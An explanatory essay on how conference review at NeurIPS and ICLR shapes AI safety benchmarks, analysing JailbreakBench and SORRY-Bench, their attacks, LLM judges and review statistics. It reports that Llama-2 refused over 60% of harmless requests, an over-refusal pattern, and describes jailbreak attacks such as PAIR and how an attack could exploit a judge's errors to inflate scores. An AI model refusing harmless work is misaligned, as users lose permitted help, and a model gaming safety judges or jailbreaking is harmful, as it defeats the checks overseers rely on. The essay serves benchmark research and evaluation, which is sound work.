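# How conference review cycles shape what AI safety benchmarks end up measuring

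## What a safety benchmark is and how a conference reviews one

An AI safety benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare how safely AI models behave. Some benchmarks test for bias or dangerous knowledge. Many others test whether a chatbot refuses to help with a harmful request, even when the user has disguised it. Model developers report the scores when they release a system, and researchers who propose a new attack or defence use the same tests to show that it works.

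Academic researchers write up most of these benchmarks for a few machine-learning conferences, chiefly NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). In this field, a conference paper is a finished, full-length publication with the same standing as a journal article. Before it is published, anonymous reviewers question and score it on a fixed timetable, and the authors often change the work in response. Those changes may make the benchmark a better measure of safety, or they may only make the paper easier to accept. There is little direct evidence on this. Most of it is correlational, and most of it concerns machine-learning papers in general.

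### The parts of a benchmark

JailbreakBench is a useful example because its parts are easy to tell apart. It appeared at NeurIPS in 2024 after some changes to its first public version. It covers jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to make a model give an answer that its safety training should prevent.

The benchmark includes 100 harmful requests, such as asking for a phishing email. Some are original and the rest come from earlier datasets, and OpenAI's usage policies guided the choice of what counts as harmful. It also includes 100 harmless requests on matching topics. Without these, a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe.

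An attack turns a harmful request into a prompt that a model is more likely to answer. JailbreakBench launched with four attacks and stores the exact prompts each one produced, so another team can run the same text against a new model or defence. Many earlier papers left out their prompts or relied on closed code, so nobody could reproduce their results.

The target models (the systems under test) were Vicuna and Llama-2, whose weights anyone can download, and dated versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All four date from 2023 or January 2024. The benchmark also sets each model to give its most likely answer instead of a random sample and, by default, to stop after 150 tokens (words or pieces of words).

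A judge then decides whether each response counts as harmful. In JailbreakBench the judge is another language model, Meta's Llama-3-70B. Researchers who submit an attack may not use that judge while developing it, because they could exploit the judge's mistakes. A public leaderboard lists the results for each attack and defence. JailbreakBench's copy of the requests on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, is listed as last updated on 26 September 2024.

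The summary score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains an answer that the judge counts as harmful. Take N harmful requests x₁ to x_N, an attack A, a target model M, and a judge J that returns 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other. Then:

ASR(A, M) = (1/N) × Σ J(xᵢ, M(A(xᵢ)))

With 100 requests, each one is worth a percentage point.

The property we want to measure is how well a model resists people who want harmful help from it. The score in the formula is much narrower because it depends on one list of requests, one attack, one version of a model and one judge. Validity is the degree to which the score reflects that resistance, and changing any term can change the score without any change in resistance.

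In JailbreakBench's first results, three of the four attacks succeeded against Llama-2 on 0%, 0% and 3% of the requests, and the fourth succeeded on 90%. A paper that had tried only the first three would have reported a nearly unbreakable model. Llama-2 also refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, compared with 9% for Vicuna, so some of its apparent safety may have come from refusing requests of all kinds. One attack did slightly worse than in earlier papers, which JailbreakBench attributes mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge.

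Conference organisers have begun to ask about this gap. In its call for benchmark papers, NeurIPS (2026) expects authors to state which claims their evaluation supports, under what assumptions and within what limits.

### One paper's way through NeurIPS 2026

Suppose a team submits a benchmark of this kind to NeurIPS in 2026. The paper goes to the Evaluations & Datasets track, which was called Datasets & Benchmarks until this year and follows the same calendar as the main conference. The dates below come from the official list (NeurIPS, 2026) and the track's reviewing guidelines, which list more detailed steps (NeurIPS, 2026).

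| Date in 2026 | Step | Who acts or decides |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 May | Abstract, then full paper with data and code | Authors submit; organisers reject papers that break the formal rules |
| 29 May to 25 June | Reviews, with emergency reviews from 6 to 20 July | Reviewers |
| 13 to 22 July | Initial meta-review | Area chair |
| 22 July | Release of reviews | Organisers |
| 22 to 27 July | Initial rebuttal | Authors |
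| 27 July to 3 August | Joint discussion | Authors, reviewers and area chair |
| 3 to 10 August | Discussion without the authors | Reviewers and area chair |
| 10 to 17 August | Final meta-review and recommendation | Area chair, in consultation with a senior area chair |
| 24 September | Decision | Senior area chairs and program chairs settle the list |
| 6 to 13 December | Conference in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris | Authors of accepted papers present |

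The reviewers are mostly other researchers in the field, many with their own papers under review. Reviewers and authors do not know each other's identities. According to the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, each reviewer rates the paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, gives an overall score from 1 to 6 and states how confident they are. They also write questions, ideally three to five, whose answers could change their mind. On the benchmark track, they may not use language models for any of this.

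Reviewers advise the area chair, a senior reviewer responsible for a set of papers, who weighs their reviews. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) describes a 2026 pilot in which the area chair gets involved earlier than before, writing an initial meta-review before the authors respond. Most often, this meta-review lists the concerns that the authors must address to improve their chances, such as an important missing baseline (an existing method or model the paper should compare its results with). The authors can then leave other complaints unanswered. A good answer to the listed concerns does not guarantee acceptance, since the area chair may still find it insufficient.

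The rebuttal is the authors' written answer to the reviews. In its July newsletter, NeurIPS (2026) said that authors could keep responding until 3 August and include additional results. This gave them about twelve days, rather than the five suggested by the calendar, which appears to end the rebuttal on 27 July, when reviewers and area chairs can first read the responses. The start of the period was disrupted when a technical fault forced NeurIPS to take the reviews offline for a time and release them again, as it announced on 23 July (NeurIPS, 2026).

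During this period, authors may report new results in their comments but cannot upload a revised version. Reviewers still base their recommendations on the paper as submitted in May.

After the discussion, the area chair goes through the proposed decisions with a senior area chair, who oversees about ten area chairs and tries to keep their standards consistent. Senior area chairs then take the decisions to the program chairs, who run the conference's reviewing. Chairs rarely overrule reviewers who all agree, and NeurIPS asks an area chair who is inclined to do so to write a justification as thorough as a full review. If someone raises an ethical concern, specialist reviewers comment on it, but only the program chairs can reject a paper on those grounds.

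After a paper is accepted, its authors prepare the camera-ready version, the final text for publication. They get ten pages, one more than at submission, and the conference expects them to revise the paper in response to the reviews. A benchmark's data and code must also be public by the camera-ready deadline. The conference schedules no second review of this version, even though it may be the first to mention a new target model or a different judge. The full-paper deadline falls 141 days before the decision and seven months before the conference.

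### What anyone can look up afterwards

All of these exchanges take place on OpenReview, the website that several large AI conferences use for reviewing. How much the public can read depends on the conference. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes closed, partially open and fully open reviewing. A closed conference publishes only the accepted papers, as ICML did until 2025.

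ICLR's review process is fully open. Under its 2027 guidelines, the conference makes reviews public as soon as authors receive them, and it keeps rejected and withdrawn papers online with their authors' names. Authors may revise the paper during the discussion, and software marks changes from the original. An outsider can therefore often see a reviewer's request and the resulting edit within the same few weeks.

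NeurIPS reviewing is partially open. The conference publishes the reviews, meta-reviews and author discussion for every accepted paper. If a paper is rejected, its authors have two weeks after the decision to opt in to publication, which makes their names and the rejection public.

This leads to survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that got through a selection. Suppose reviewers often ask for more target models. In a record of accepted papers, a reader would see the request, the added models and the acceptance, and might conclude that adding models gets benchmarks accepted. The record would omit papers that added models and were still rejected. It would also omit benchmarks that reviewers rejected because their measures were unfamiliar, and those matter most if review does narrow what benchmarks measure.

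ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions to its 2026 conference. It accepted 5,355 and rejected 8,408, while authors withdrew 5,042. If ICLR published only accepted papers, more than two thirds of the submissions would be missing from the public record. The missing papers can include some that reviewers came to rate more highly. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) found that 44% of the ICLR 2025 papers whose scores rose after the rebuttal were still not accepted.

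ICLR's records leave out papers that authors chose not to submit. Kargaran and colleagues argue that the conference's openness frees studies of these records from survivorship bias, but that holds only for selection after submission. Rao and colleagues surveyed 2,385 participants in the review process, and 28.4% of authors said they sometimes refrain from submitting to fully open conferences. More than half of those who explained why feared that a visible rejection would prejudice the next reviewers. Others held back work they considered incomplete. The survey did not separate out safety researchers, so it is unknown whether safety benchmarks are scarcer at ICLR for this reason.

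Even when the record is fully open, the public sees only the latest version of each review. If a reviewer raises a score from 5 to 6 during the discussion, OpenReview keeps the older version but publicly shows only the 6. It handles edits to the text of a review the same way. Successive PDFs of the paper remain available, so someone who looks up an ICLR paper a year later can reconstruct how the paper changed, but not how the reviewers' opinion of it did.

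The remedy is to copy the scores while the review cycle is running. Kargaran and colleagues saved them when ICLR released its reviews in 2024 and 2025, and compared them with the scores after the rebuttal. In *Paper Copilot*, Yang, Wei and Pei (2025) describe a system that takes timestamped snapshots throughout the discussion. They found that the overall rating changed for 54.8% of papers at ICLR 2025, so the ratings now displayed for those papers are not the original ones. The two studies share an author and release their data through the same platform, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. For conferences that keep reviews private, Yang and colleagues rely on authors who volunteer their scores, and they acknowledge that these authors may not be typical.

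The ICLR 2026 review records have the opposite defect. In November 2025 a flaw in OpenReview exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs, and some reviewers received threats and offers of bribes. The organisers froze the discussion, assigned every paper to a new area chair and restored the text and scores of all reviews to their state before the discussion began (ICLR, 2025). Only the initial scores survive for that year, unless somebody copied the later ones before the reset. Comparing the displayed scores with those from earlier years would therefore mix ratings from before the rebuttal with ratings from after it.

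At both conferences, reviewers and area chairs confer after the authors' part is over, and those discussions never become public. A request that decided the outcome may have come up only there. The new initial meta-reviews at NeurIPS should help, because area chairs use them to record in July which concerns they thought decisive. But NeurIPS expects most final meta-reviews to be quick edits of the initial ones. If area chairs edit the text in place, readers may see only the later version, as they do with scores.

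To show that review altered a benchmark, one has to establish what changed, when it changed and who asked for the change. Comparing the submission with the camera-ready text, and with the preprint if there is one (a copy that the authors made public without waiting for review), shows what changed. It also matters which part changed, because a new judge can alter every score in a paper, unlike a longer list of related work. Dates can rule out some edits, since one that was public before 22 July cannot be a response to reviews that the authors received on that day. It is hardest to establish whether a reviewer prompted a change, because a reviewer may ask for a newer target model that the authors were about to add anyway, and the records would look the same as if the request had led to the edit.

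## What the conference tracks accept

A conference's rules can shape a benchmark before anyone reviews it. Authors read the rules before they start building, and few will spend months on a project that the organisers would turn away. Nobody keeps a record of the benchmarks that researchers dropped at that stage, so any claim about what the rules discouraged is an inference from the rules themselves, the changes organisers have made to them, and the mix of papers accepted.

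### The Datasets and Benchmarks track

NeurIPS created a separate track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021 because, as it explained in a later post, such work often differed from the usual research paper about an algorithm. Teams whose main product was a benchmark could now submit it to reviewers who expected one.

Submissions to the NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track grew 84% from 2023 to 2024, then just under 10% the following year. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) gives the counts as 987 for 2023, 1,820 for 2024 and 1,995 for 2025. The main track is still about eleven times as large. It received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290 of them (24.52%), according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

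In 2024, the smaller track accepted 25.3% of submissions, about the same as the main track's 25.8%. The smaller track's chairs describe this as a first step towards holding both kinds of paper to the same standard, after years in which the track had largely set its own. In 2025, the two tracks worked together to recruit reviewers and used similar procedures for settling disagreements.

A shared standard is awkward to apply to benchmarks, though. The chairs noticed that reviewers' scores tend to be higher and closer together than in the main track. They suggest this is because a dataset is seldom technically wrong in the way an algorithm can be, and because its value is partly a matter of opinion, since a dataset for a small, neglected area may be worth as much as one for a famous problem. Chairs can't easily choose between papers with similar scores, so in 2025 senior area chairs ranked the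 papers they were responsible for and had to describe in detail the merits of any paper below the track's average score of 4.25.

A safety benchmark with no obvious faults can still be rejected, because about one paper in four gets in. Somebody has to argue that it deserves a slot more than another competent benchmark does. That argument may be easier to make for a benchmark that reports a familiar success rate on familiar models than for one that measures something new. The chairs published no figures by topic, so nobody can check this from their account.

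### What got in, and how closely reviewers looked

NeurIPS found that 84% of the papers its datasets track accepted in 2025 introduced a new dataset as part of a benchmark or other evaluation. This figure is subject to survivorship bias because it covers only accepted papers. If rejected papers introduced datasets just as often, it reflects what authors submitted rather than a preference for new data. The track's rules could still have influenced those submissions, because a track named after datasets will attract papers that introduce them.

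After the decisions, the organisers ran an anonymous survey, and 851 authors and 155 reviewers replied. Of those reviewers, 11% (about 17 people) said they had based their evaluation on the paper alone, without looking at the data directly. Less than 6% of the track's 2,680 reviewers replied, and people who skip the data may also be more likely to skip a survey, so the true share could be higher.

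A reviewer who reads a safety benchmark's paper without opening the data can judge whether the paper describes its harmful requests clearly. That reviewer will not notice if half of the requests are near-copies of one another, or if some of them are harmless.

A quarter of the authors who replied to the NeurIPS survey said that the quality of reviewing needed to improve. Some complained that reviewers cared more about new methods than about real-world impact, while others mentioned reviewers who barely took part in the rebuttal or relied on AI-generated feedback. NeurIPS gives no separate count for the complaint about novelty, so up to 25% of respondents could have made it. Because the survey records authors' opinions, it cannot establish whether reviewers favoured novelty.

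### Rules about data

Organisers of the 2025 NeurIPS conference could also reject a paper without review if it broke their rules for sharing new data. NeurIPS (2025) required authors to put new datasets on an established hosting site, or on one of their own if the dataset needed it, and to let reviewers open them without asking for permission. Each dataset also had to come with a Croissant file, a standard description of its contents that software can read.

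Under the 2026 rules, the file must also describe the dataset's limitations, likely biases and intended use, according to *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026). Few authors supplied this information in 2025, when it was optional. The new fields should make it easier to see what a benchmark's authors think it can and cannot measure. Software checks whether authors have filled in the fields, but only a human reviewer can tell whether the answers are good.

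Several of these rules bear on safety benchmarks in particular, although NeurIPS wrote them for datasets of every kind:

- **Secret test cases.** A developer can train a model on public prompts, deliberately or by accident, and the score then improves without the model becoming safer. Keeping some prompts secret prevents this. The FAQ from NeurIPS (2026) allows a private portion but says that the public portion should be the paper's main contribution.
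- **Dangerous content.** Authors may restrict who can download a dataset only if the public good demands it. They must also use an established procedure that gives a large section of the public rapid access and will operate for many years. The FAQ's example is PhysioNet, a repository of medical data. A team whose questions could help somebody build a weapon would have to find or set up something similar.
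- **Changes after submission.** Data must be in final form by the full-paper deadline. If authors later change it in a way that invalidates the reviews, NeurIPS may remove the paper at any point up to publication.
- **Human participants.** For user studies and for red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, the reviewing guidelines from NeurIPS call for approval from an ethics board or an equivalent document, and confirmation that participants received fair pay.

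Each rule has good reasons behind it. Reviewers cannot check data they cannot open, and a benchmark that changes during review is no longer the one they assessed. But a fixed, public list of prompts meets all the rules with little effort, while a test that depends on secrecy, frequent updates or skilled human attackers takes more work or fits the track badly. No study has measured whether this steers safety researchers towards fixed lists. Such lists are also cheaper to build and run, so the rules may only add to a preference researchers already had.

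### Many safety datasets, few in wide use

In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues reviewed 144 open text datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. They started from their own list, asked other researchers for suggestions and then followed references from paper to paper. They defined safety broadly, to include social bias and moral values as well as harmful requests. Of the 144 datasets, 112 were for evaluation only.

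Researchers published nine of these datasets up to the end of 2020, 16 in 2021, 17 in 2022, 43 in 2023 and 59 in 2024. The NeurIPS track grew over the same years, but it can explain only a little of this rise, because NeurIPS published only 18 of the 144 datasets. Röttger and colleagues link the rise to the public interest and concern that followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Language-processing conferences, such as ACL and EMNLP, published 68 of the datasets, and another 32 had appeared only as preprints or blog posts. ICLR published 10 and ICML five, which brings the total for the three machine-learning conferences to 33, or 23%, although their paper gives the share as 19.7%. The rules of these three conferences therefore applied directly to fewer than a quarter of the datasets, though Röttger and colleagues saw a slight shift towards them.

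The review also examined which datasets developers used to test their models for safety. It covered the 29 model releases behind the top 50 entries on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, as of July 2024. Developers reported some safety results for 16 of these releases and used an open dataset for 13. They used only 14 open datasets in total, six of them just once. They used TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, for eight releases and BBQ, a test of social bias, for six.

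Nine popular benchmark suites, which each combine several tests, drew on 26 open safety datasets. Seventeen of those datasets appeared in only one suite.

These numbers have limits. Many of the 59 datasets from 2024 came out too late for a model released by July of that year. The review also did not count uses in academic papers, which may include datasets that developers ignore. Developers could also use private data, and 11 of the 16 releases with safety results relied on it at least partly. Even so, publishing a new safety dataset was evidently much easier than getting a developer to adopt it. The five open datasets that developers used most dated from 2020 or 2022, although more than two thirds of the 144 came out in 2023 or later.

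In 2024, 34 of the 59 new datasets took some or all of their entries from earlier ones, compared with 10 of 43 the year before. Counting datasets therefore overstates how much new testing material the field produced. Röttger and colleagues also found clear gaps. They counted 113 datasets in English only, and very few that drew on people's ordinary conversations with chatbots.

If a conference rewards new datasets and gives less weight to whether anyone uses them, we would expect many datasets and little reuse. The review by Röttger and colleagues is consistent with that explanation, but equally consistent with their description of a young field in which many teams worked in parallel.

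### The 2026 change to Evaluations and Datasets

The track widened its scope when it changed its name. NeurIPS (2026) explained that researchers often disagree because they evaluate their systems differently, so evaluation should be studied in its own right. The track now treats benchmarks as one kind of evaluation, alongside user studies, audits and red-teaming.

The calls for papers from NeurIPS for 2025 and NeurIPS for 2026 differ as follows.

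| Subject | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism of existing work | Audits of datasets and of how researchers use them | Also reproductions, stress tests, negative results and studies of saturation |
| Claims that the work supports | Not mentioned | Authors must state them, with assumptions and limits |
| Better results than earlier work | Not mentioned | No need to outperform earlier work |
| Authors' names | Authors may show or hide them | Hidden, with exceptions for some datasets |
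| Code | Mandatory for datasets and benchmarks | Mandatory if the main contribution is something others run |

Saturation, in the first row, means that most current models score so near a benchmark's limit that it no longer separates them. A paper showing that a popular safety test had reached this point would fit the 2026 call, which names saturation. It could probably have entered in 2025 too, since that year's call welcomed work on "significant problems with existing datasets and their use", but the 2026 wording makes the invitation much clearer.

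Authors still have to choose between this track and the main one, and they cannot switch later. NeurIPS tells them in its FAQ to go by their main contribution and, in unclear cases, by how they want reviewers to judge the paper. Suppose a team has a new jailbreak and has written new prompts to test it on. If the team presents the jailbreak as its main contribution, the paper goes to the main track and the prompts become supporting evidence. Reviewers there may examine the prompts less closely than they would a benchmark, even if later papers use them as one.

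Despite the change in scope, reviewers still rate originality under the NeurIPS guidelines, but originality now covers much more than new methods. Authors can earn credit for it by exposing a failure, evaluating existing methods or framing a new metric. A dataset without a clear use in evaluation is not enough on its own. Reviewers who say a paper lacks novelty should cite the earlier work they have in mind.

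If a team found that a widely used judge counts many refusals as harmful answers, its paper would be original under the guidelines because it exposes a failure in an existing evaluation, even with no new dataset and no improvement over a baseline. If another team carefully reran a popular benchmark and got the same scores as before, the result would be worth knowing, since many other papers may depend on those scores. But it would offer few of the new insights about existing evaluations that reviewers look for in replications. For a new metric or protocol, the guidelines suggest asking whether it would change the conclusions of existing benchmarks.

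The 2026 rules therefore define novelty more broadly but still reward it. This should help researchers who find faults in safety benchmarks, but it does much less for those who find that a benchmark works. There is also a risk that researchers will look for faults because faults are easier to publish, although NeurIPS says negative results need careful, controlled analysis.

Authors received the first decisions under these rules in September, but as of early December there appears to be no public count of the renamed track's submissions or accepted papers, and no breakdown by type of contribution. The most useful figure would be the share of accepted papers that introduce new datasets, which was 84% in 2025. Even a large fall could partly reflect the track's wider scope, which also invites papers that would previously have gone to the main track.

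### A separate track for reproducing results

NeurIPS's organisers have acknowledged that novelty is a poor standard for some useful work. They write in *MLRC 2026* (2026) that the field does not easily reward reproducibility studies, which propose no new architectures, beat no records and introduce no new datasets. The post announced that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) would become an official NeurIPS track. Joelle Pineau started the challenge at ICLR in 2018 to see whether researchers could systematically repeat published results.

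Unlike the other tracks, the new one requires authors to first get their study into *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that reviews papers all year round. A committee then briefly checks that the study suits the track. According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, authors present accepted papers at the conference in Sydney, but the papers are part of TMLR's proceedings, not NeurIPS's. The track is open to successful, partial and failed replications. The team that reran a safety benchmark and confirmed its scores would have a better chance here than in Evaluations & Datasets.

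The call covers only claims published from 2025 onwards. As written, that would exclude a study that simply reproduced JailbreakBench, which appeared in 2024. Later papers often rely most on older benchmarks, so a failed replication of one could affect many other results.

MLRC (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, which their authors will present on 10 December. Judging by the titles, none repeats a test of whether chatbots refuse harmful requests. The closest are two studies of the same method for making model outputs fairer, one of a defence against malicious editing of people's photographs, and one of how reliably AI agents use the web. One year with 16 papers is weak evidence of what the track will attract later. For now it is much smaller than the main track, which accepted 5,290 papers in 2025.

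### How much depends on chance

Acceptance also depends on who reviews the paper. In 2021, NeurIPS measured this by having two committees independently review each of 882 papers, about 10% of its submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 23.0% of the papers. If NeurIPS had rerun the whole process, 50.6% of the accepted papers would have changed.

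The second number sounds much worse than the first, but they describe the same result. Most papers were rejections that both committees agreed on, which keeps overall disagreement low. Let *a* be the share of papers that each committee accepts and *d* the share on which they disagree. On average, half of the disagreements are papers that the first committee accepted and the second rejected. The share of the first committee's accepted papers that the second would reject is then:

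(d / 2) / a = 0.115 / a

This comes to 50.6% when *a* is about 22.7%. If two committees each accepted 22.7% of papers by lottery, they would disagree on 35% of all papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773), and 77% of the accepted papers would change. The real committees agreed clearly more often than a lottery would, but they were still far from full agreement.

NeurIPS ran a smaller version of the experiment in 2014, with similar results, so reviewing did not become much more arbitrary as the conference grew between 2014 and 2021. The 2023 analysis also suggests that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions. The figures are from 2021 and may not describe reviewing in 2026, because the conference has more than doubled in size since then.

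The experiment tested main-conference papers, and nobody has published an equivalent for benchmark papers. The track's chairs said in 2025 that scores were tightly bunched, which is a reason to expect at least as much disagreement, since a small difference in opinion can move a paper far up or down the ranking. The chairs introduced their ranking and written justifications to deal with this problem but have not reported how well these work.

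The experiment measured committees' decisions, so the effect on authors has to be inferred. The clearest incentive is to resubmit. If a borderline paper has an even chance each time and the decisions are independent, it has an 87.5% chance of getting into at least one of three conferences without any improvement. Another incentive is to write more papers. A team could spend three extra months checking its judge against human ratings, or use the time to produce a second benchmark. The checks would make the first benchmark more trustworthy but might raise its chances of acceptance only slightly, particularly if reviewers never open the data, while a second benchmark would give the team another chance of acceptance.

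Authors who cannot predict their reviewers may choose a design that few people would object to. They would then favour familiar prompts, models and success rates over a measure that would divide reviewers.

Disagreement between committees can also help unusual work. A safety benchmark that uses an unfamiliar measure would be rejected everywhere if every committee disliked such measures, but when committees differ, it may eventually reach reviewers who see its value. Each resubmission takes several months, however, and the models it tested may be out of date by the time it is accepted.

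## What reviewers ask for and how benchmarks change before publication

Reviewers can ask for changes to a benchmark before publication, but no one appears to have counted what they request for safety benchmarks in particular. The closest evidence is Kargaran and colleagues' study of ICLR reviews, which covers all kinds of machine-learning papers.

### The criticisms that go with low scores

Kargaran and colleagues collected 19,077 papers from ICLR 2024 and 2025, with 74,776 reviews. They sampled 4,000 of the papers, spread evenly across different rebuttal outcomes, and used the language model GPT-4o to label every strength and weakness that reviewers mentioned. For each one, the model chose a category from a fixed list that included novelty, experiments, data and writing, and then a more specific complaint or compliment within that category.

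Two of the researchers drew up the list after reading the reviews of 20 papers and checked it on ten more. GPT-4o's labels matched their own 84% of the time. That is fairly good agreement, but ten papers are a very small test.

The researchers then looked for the labels that best predicted a reviewer's initial rating. They put the ratings into four bands: low (1 or 3), 5, 6, and high (8 or 10). Their method was multinomial logistic regression, which estimates the probability of each band from a set of features:

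P(band c) = exp(b_c + Σ_j w_cj x_j) / Σ_k exp(b_k + Σ_j w_kj x_j)

Here x_j is the value of feature j, such as the appearance of a complaint about novelty, and b_c is a constant. The coefficient w_cj describes how the chances of band c rise or fall as the feature increases. Each feature has four coefficients, one for each band, and the study ranks features by the average size of the four, ignoring plus and minus signs. These came out highest:

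| Feature of the review | Average size of coefficient |
|---|---|
| Criticism of novelty or contribution | 0.47 |
| Criticism of experiments or evaluation | 0.32 |
| Length of the weaknesses section | 0.25 |
| Praise for writing or presentation | 0.23 |
| Criticism of the method or its technical soundness | 0.23 |
| Criticism of the motivation | 0.20 |

The researchers put all features on a common scale, so the numbers are comparable. Criticism of novelty counted about one and a half times as much as criticism of experiments. But the numbers are not points on the rating scale, so a complaint about novelty does not lower a paper's rating by 0.47 points.

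Reviewers' most common complaints about novelty were that a paper overlapped with earlier work, lacked originality or made no clear contribution. When criticizing experiments, they most often said that baselines were weak or missing, or that the paper used too few datasets or covered too narrow a domain. They also asked for missing ablations (tests that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes) and for the details needed to reproduce the results.

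These features predicted ratings only moderately well. The full model reached a macro F1 score of 0.49, where 1 is perfect. A model that used only the number of words the reviewer had written about strengths and weaknesses reached 0.43, so adding what reviewers complained about improved the predictions only a little.

Kargaran and colleagues stress that their results are correlational. A reviewer who has already decided against a paper may call it unoriginal because that is an easy objection to write. Papers with weak baselines may also have other faults that reviewers dislike more. So the results don't show that adding a baseline would have raised a paper's score.

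The study's categories also make its results harder to apply to benchmarks. Suppose a reviewer objects that a benchmark's judge counts polite refusals as harmful answers. The nearest labels, "Evaluation metrics not well justified" and "No human evaluation when needed", both belong to the experiments category, and the researchers told GPT-4o to use an existing label even if the connection was as weak as 1%. An objection that the benchmark measures the wrong thing would therefore end up in the same category as a request for one more baseline, and the 0.32 covers both. Neither label is among the most common complaints the study lists, but it does not report how often either appeared.

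### Wider coverage and better measurement

Reviewers of a safety benchmark can ask for more coverage or question its validity. Those who want more coverage ask the authors to run the same kind of test on more material, such as newer target models, more attacks or more languages. Those concerned about validity ask whether the score means what the authors think it means. For example, they may ask whether people agree with the judge, whether a model that refused everything would get a perfect score, or whether somebody might really send the harmful requests.

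Complaints about weak baselines and too few datasets mostly concern coverage. If safety reviewers behave like ICLR reviewers in general, they probably ask for coverage more often. Gaps in coverage are also easier to spot, because a reviewer can see a missing model by glancing at the results table but has to read the scored responses to find a faulty judge. The NeurIPS survey found that some benchmark-track reviewers never looked at the data directly.

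Coverage can also take much less work to add. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models refuse unsafe requests. Once a model's answers have been collected, the benchmark's automated judge can score them all in about ten seconds on a single GPU. But the team first had to collect 7,200 human labels to find out whether judges like this one could be trusted. If the six authors who did the labelling shared it equally, each read 1,200 responses. Adding another target model at a reviewer's request therefore takes an afternoon, while resolving a reviewer's doubts about the human labels may take weeks.

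The two kinds of request can overlap. A new attack adds coverage, but it can also show that the earlier attacks were too weak to support the paper's conclusion.

### How two benchmarks changed

Comparing a benchmark's first preprint with a later version shows how it changed. The table does this for JailbreakBench and for SORRY-Bench, which appeared at ICLR in 2025.

| | JailbreakBench, first preprint (March 2024) | JailbreakBench, published | SORRY-Bench, first preprint (June 2024) | SORRY-Bench, revised |
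|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100 | 100 | 450 | 440 |
| Harmless requests | None | 100 | None | None |
| Target models | 4 | The same 4 | Over 40 | Over 50 |
| Attacks or rewordings | 3 attacks | 4 attacks | 20 kinds of rewording | 20 kinds of rewording |
| Defences | 2 | 5 | None | None |
| Judge | Llama Guard | Llama-3-70B | Fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model | Fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model |
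| Human labels | 100 | 300 | 7,200 | Over 7,000 |
| Main claim | Llama-2 resists attacks better than the other models | One attack succeeds against Llama-2 on 90% of requests | Models differ widely in what they refuse, and a small judge can match a large one | Unchanged |

JailbreakBench changed much more than SORRY-Bench, and several of its changes improved the measurement. Its arXiv note lists more attacks, more defences, a more accurate judge and more human labels.

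### JailbreakBench: a new attack and a new judge

Adding a fourth attack made the largest difference. The first preprint of *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) reported that three attacks on Llama-2 succeeded on 4%, 2% and 0% of the requests. It concluded that Llama-2 was more robust than Vicuna and the two GPT models, probably because Meta had trained it on jailbreak prompts. The published version added the fourth attack, which succeeded on 90% of the requests.

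The added attack widened the benchmark's coverage, but it also overturned the preprint's conclusion because it was strong enough to expose weaknesses that the first three attacks had missed. Including at least one attack that strong matters more than the number of attacks. Ten more attacks as weak as the first three would have made the preprint look more thorough without making its conclusion more accurate.

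The choice of judge was also a weak point in the first preprint. Chao and colleagues compared six judges on 100 responses to requests from AdvBench, an earlier dataset. Three experts labelled each response, and the majority label was taken as correct. GPT-4 agreed with that label on 88% of the responses, the highest rate of the six. Llama Guard, which Meta trained to detect unsafe text, agreed on 76%. The team still chose Llama Guard because it was open and rarely mistook a harmless response for a harmful one. GPT-4 was expensive, and OpenAI could change it at any time, which would make old and new results hard to compare.

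However, Llama Guard often made the opposite mistake, missing 47% of the responses the experts considered harmful, compared with 7% for GPT-4. The published percentages imply that 43 of the 100 responses were harmful and that Llama Guard missed 20 of them. With so few harmful examples, one different label would have moved the miss rate by more than two percentage points, which is a good reason to want a larger sample.

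Errors like these can change a benchmark's results a great deal. If *t* is the true share of harmful responses, *m* the share of those that the judge misses, and *f* the share of harmless responses that it wrongly counts as harmful, then:

reported success rate = t × (1 − m) + (1 − t) × f

Suppose an attack's true success rate is 60%. Given each judge's error rates, the benchmark would report about 35% with Llama Guard (*m* = 0.47, *f* = 0.07) and about 62% with GPT-4 (*m* = 0.07, *f* = 0.16). The model would look far safer under Llama Guard, although its answers would be the same.

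The first preprint's results suggest that these error rates did not hold on the benchmark. A judge that misses 47% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 7% of harmless ones cannot report a success rate above 53%, yet Llama Guard reported 82% for an attack called PAIR against Vicuna. PAIR uses one language model to write and revise prompts for another, and Chao and colleagues give an example submission in which the benchmark's own judge guides this process. An attack built this way could learn to produce responses that the judge recognises as harmful, which is why the published benchmark forbids it.

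That can't be the whole explanation, because a fixed, hand-written prompt also scored 79% against Vicuna without any such search. More likely, the harmful responses in the benchmark were easier for Llama Guard to recognise than those in the AdvBench sample. In either case, 100 labels from another dataset did not reliably predict how well the judge would work on this benchmark.

The 100 harmless requests filled a different gap. The first preprint reported that a defence called SmoothLLM, which runs several randomly altered copies of each prompt, cut PAIR's success rate against GPT-3.5 from 76% to 12%. Without harmless requests, readers could not tell whether SmoothLLM had blocked the attack or made the model refuse far more requests of every kind.

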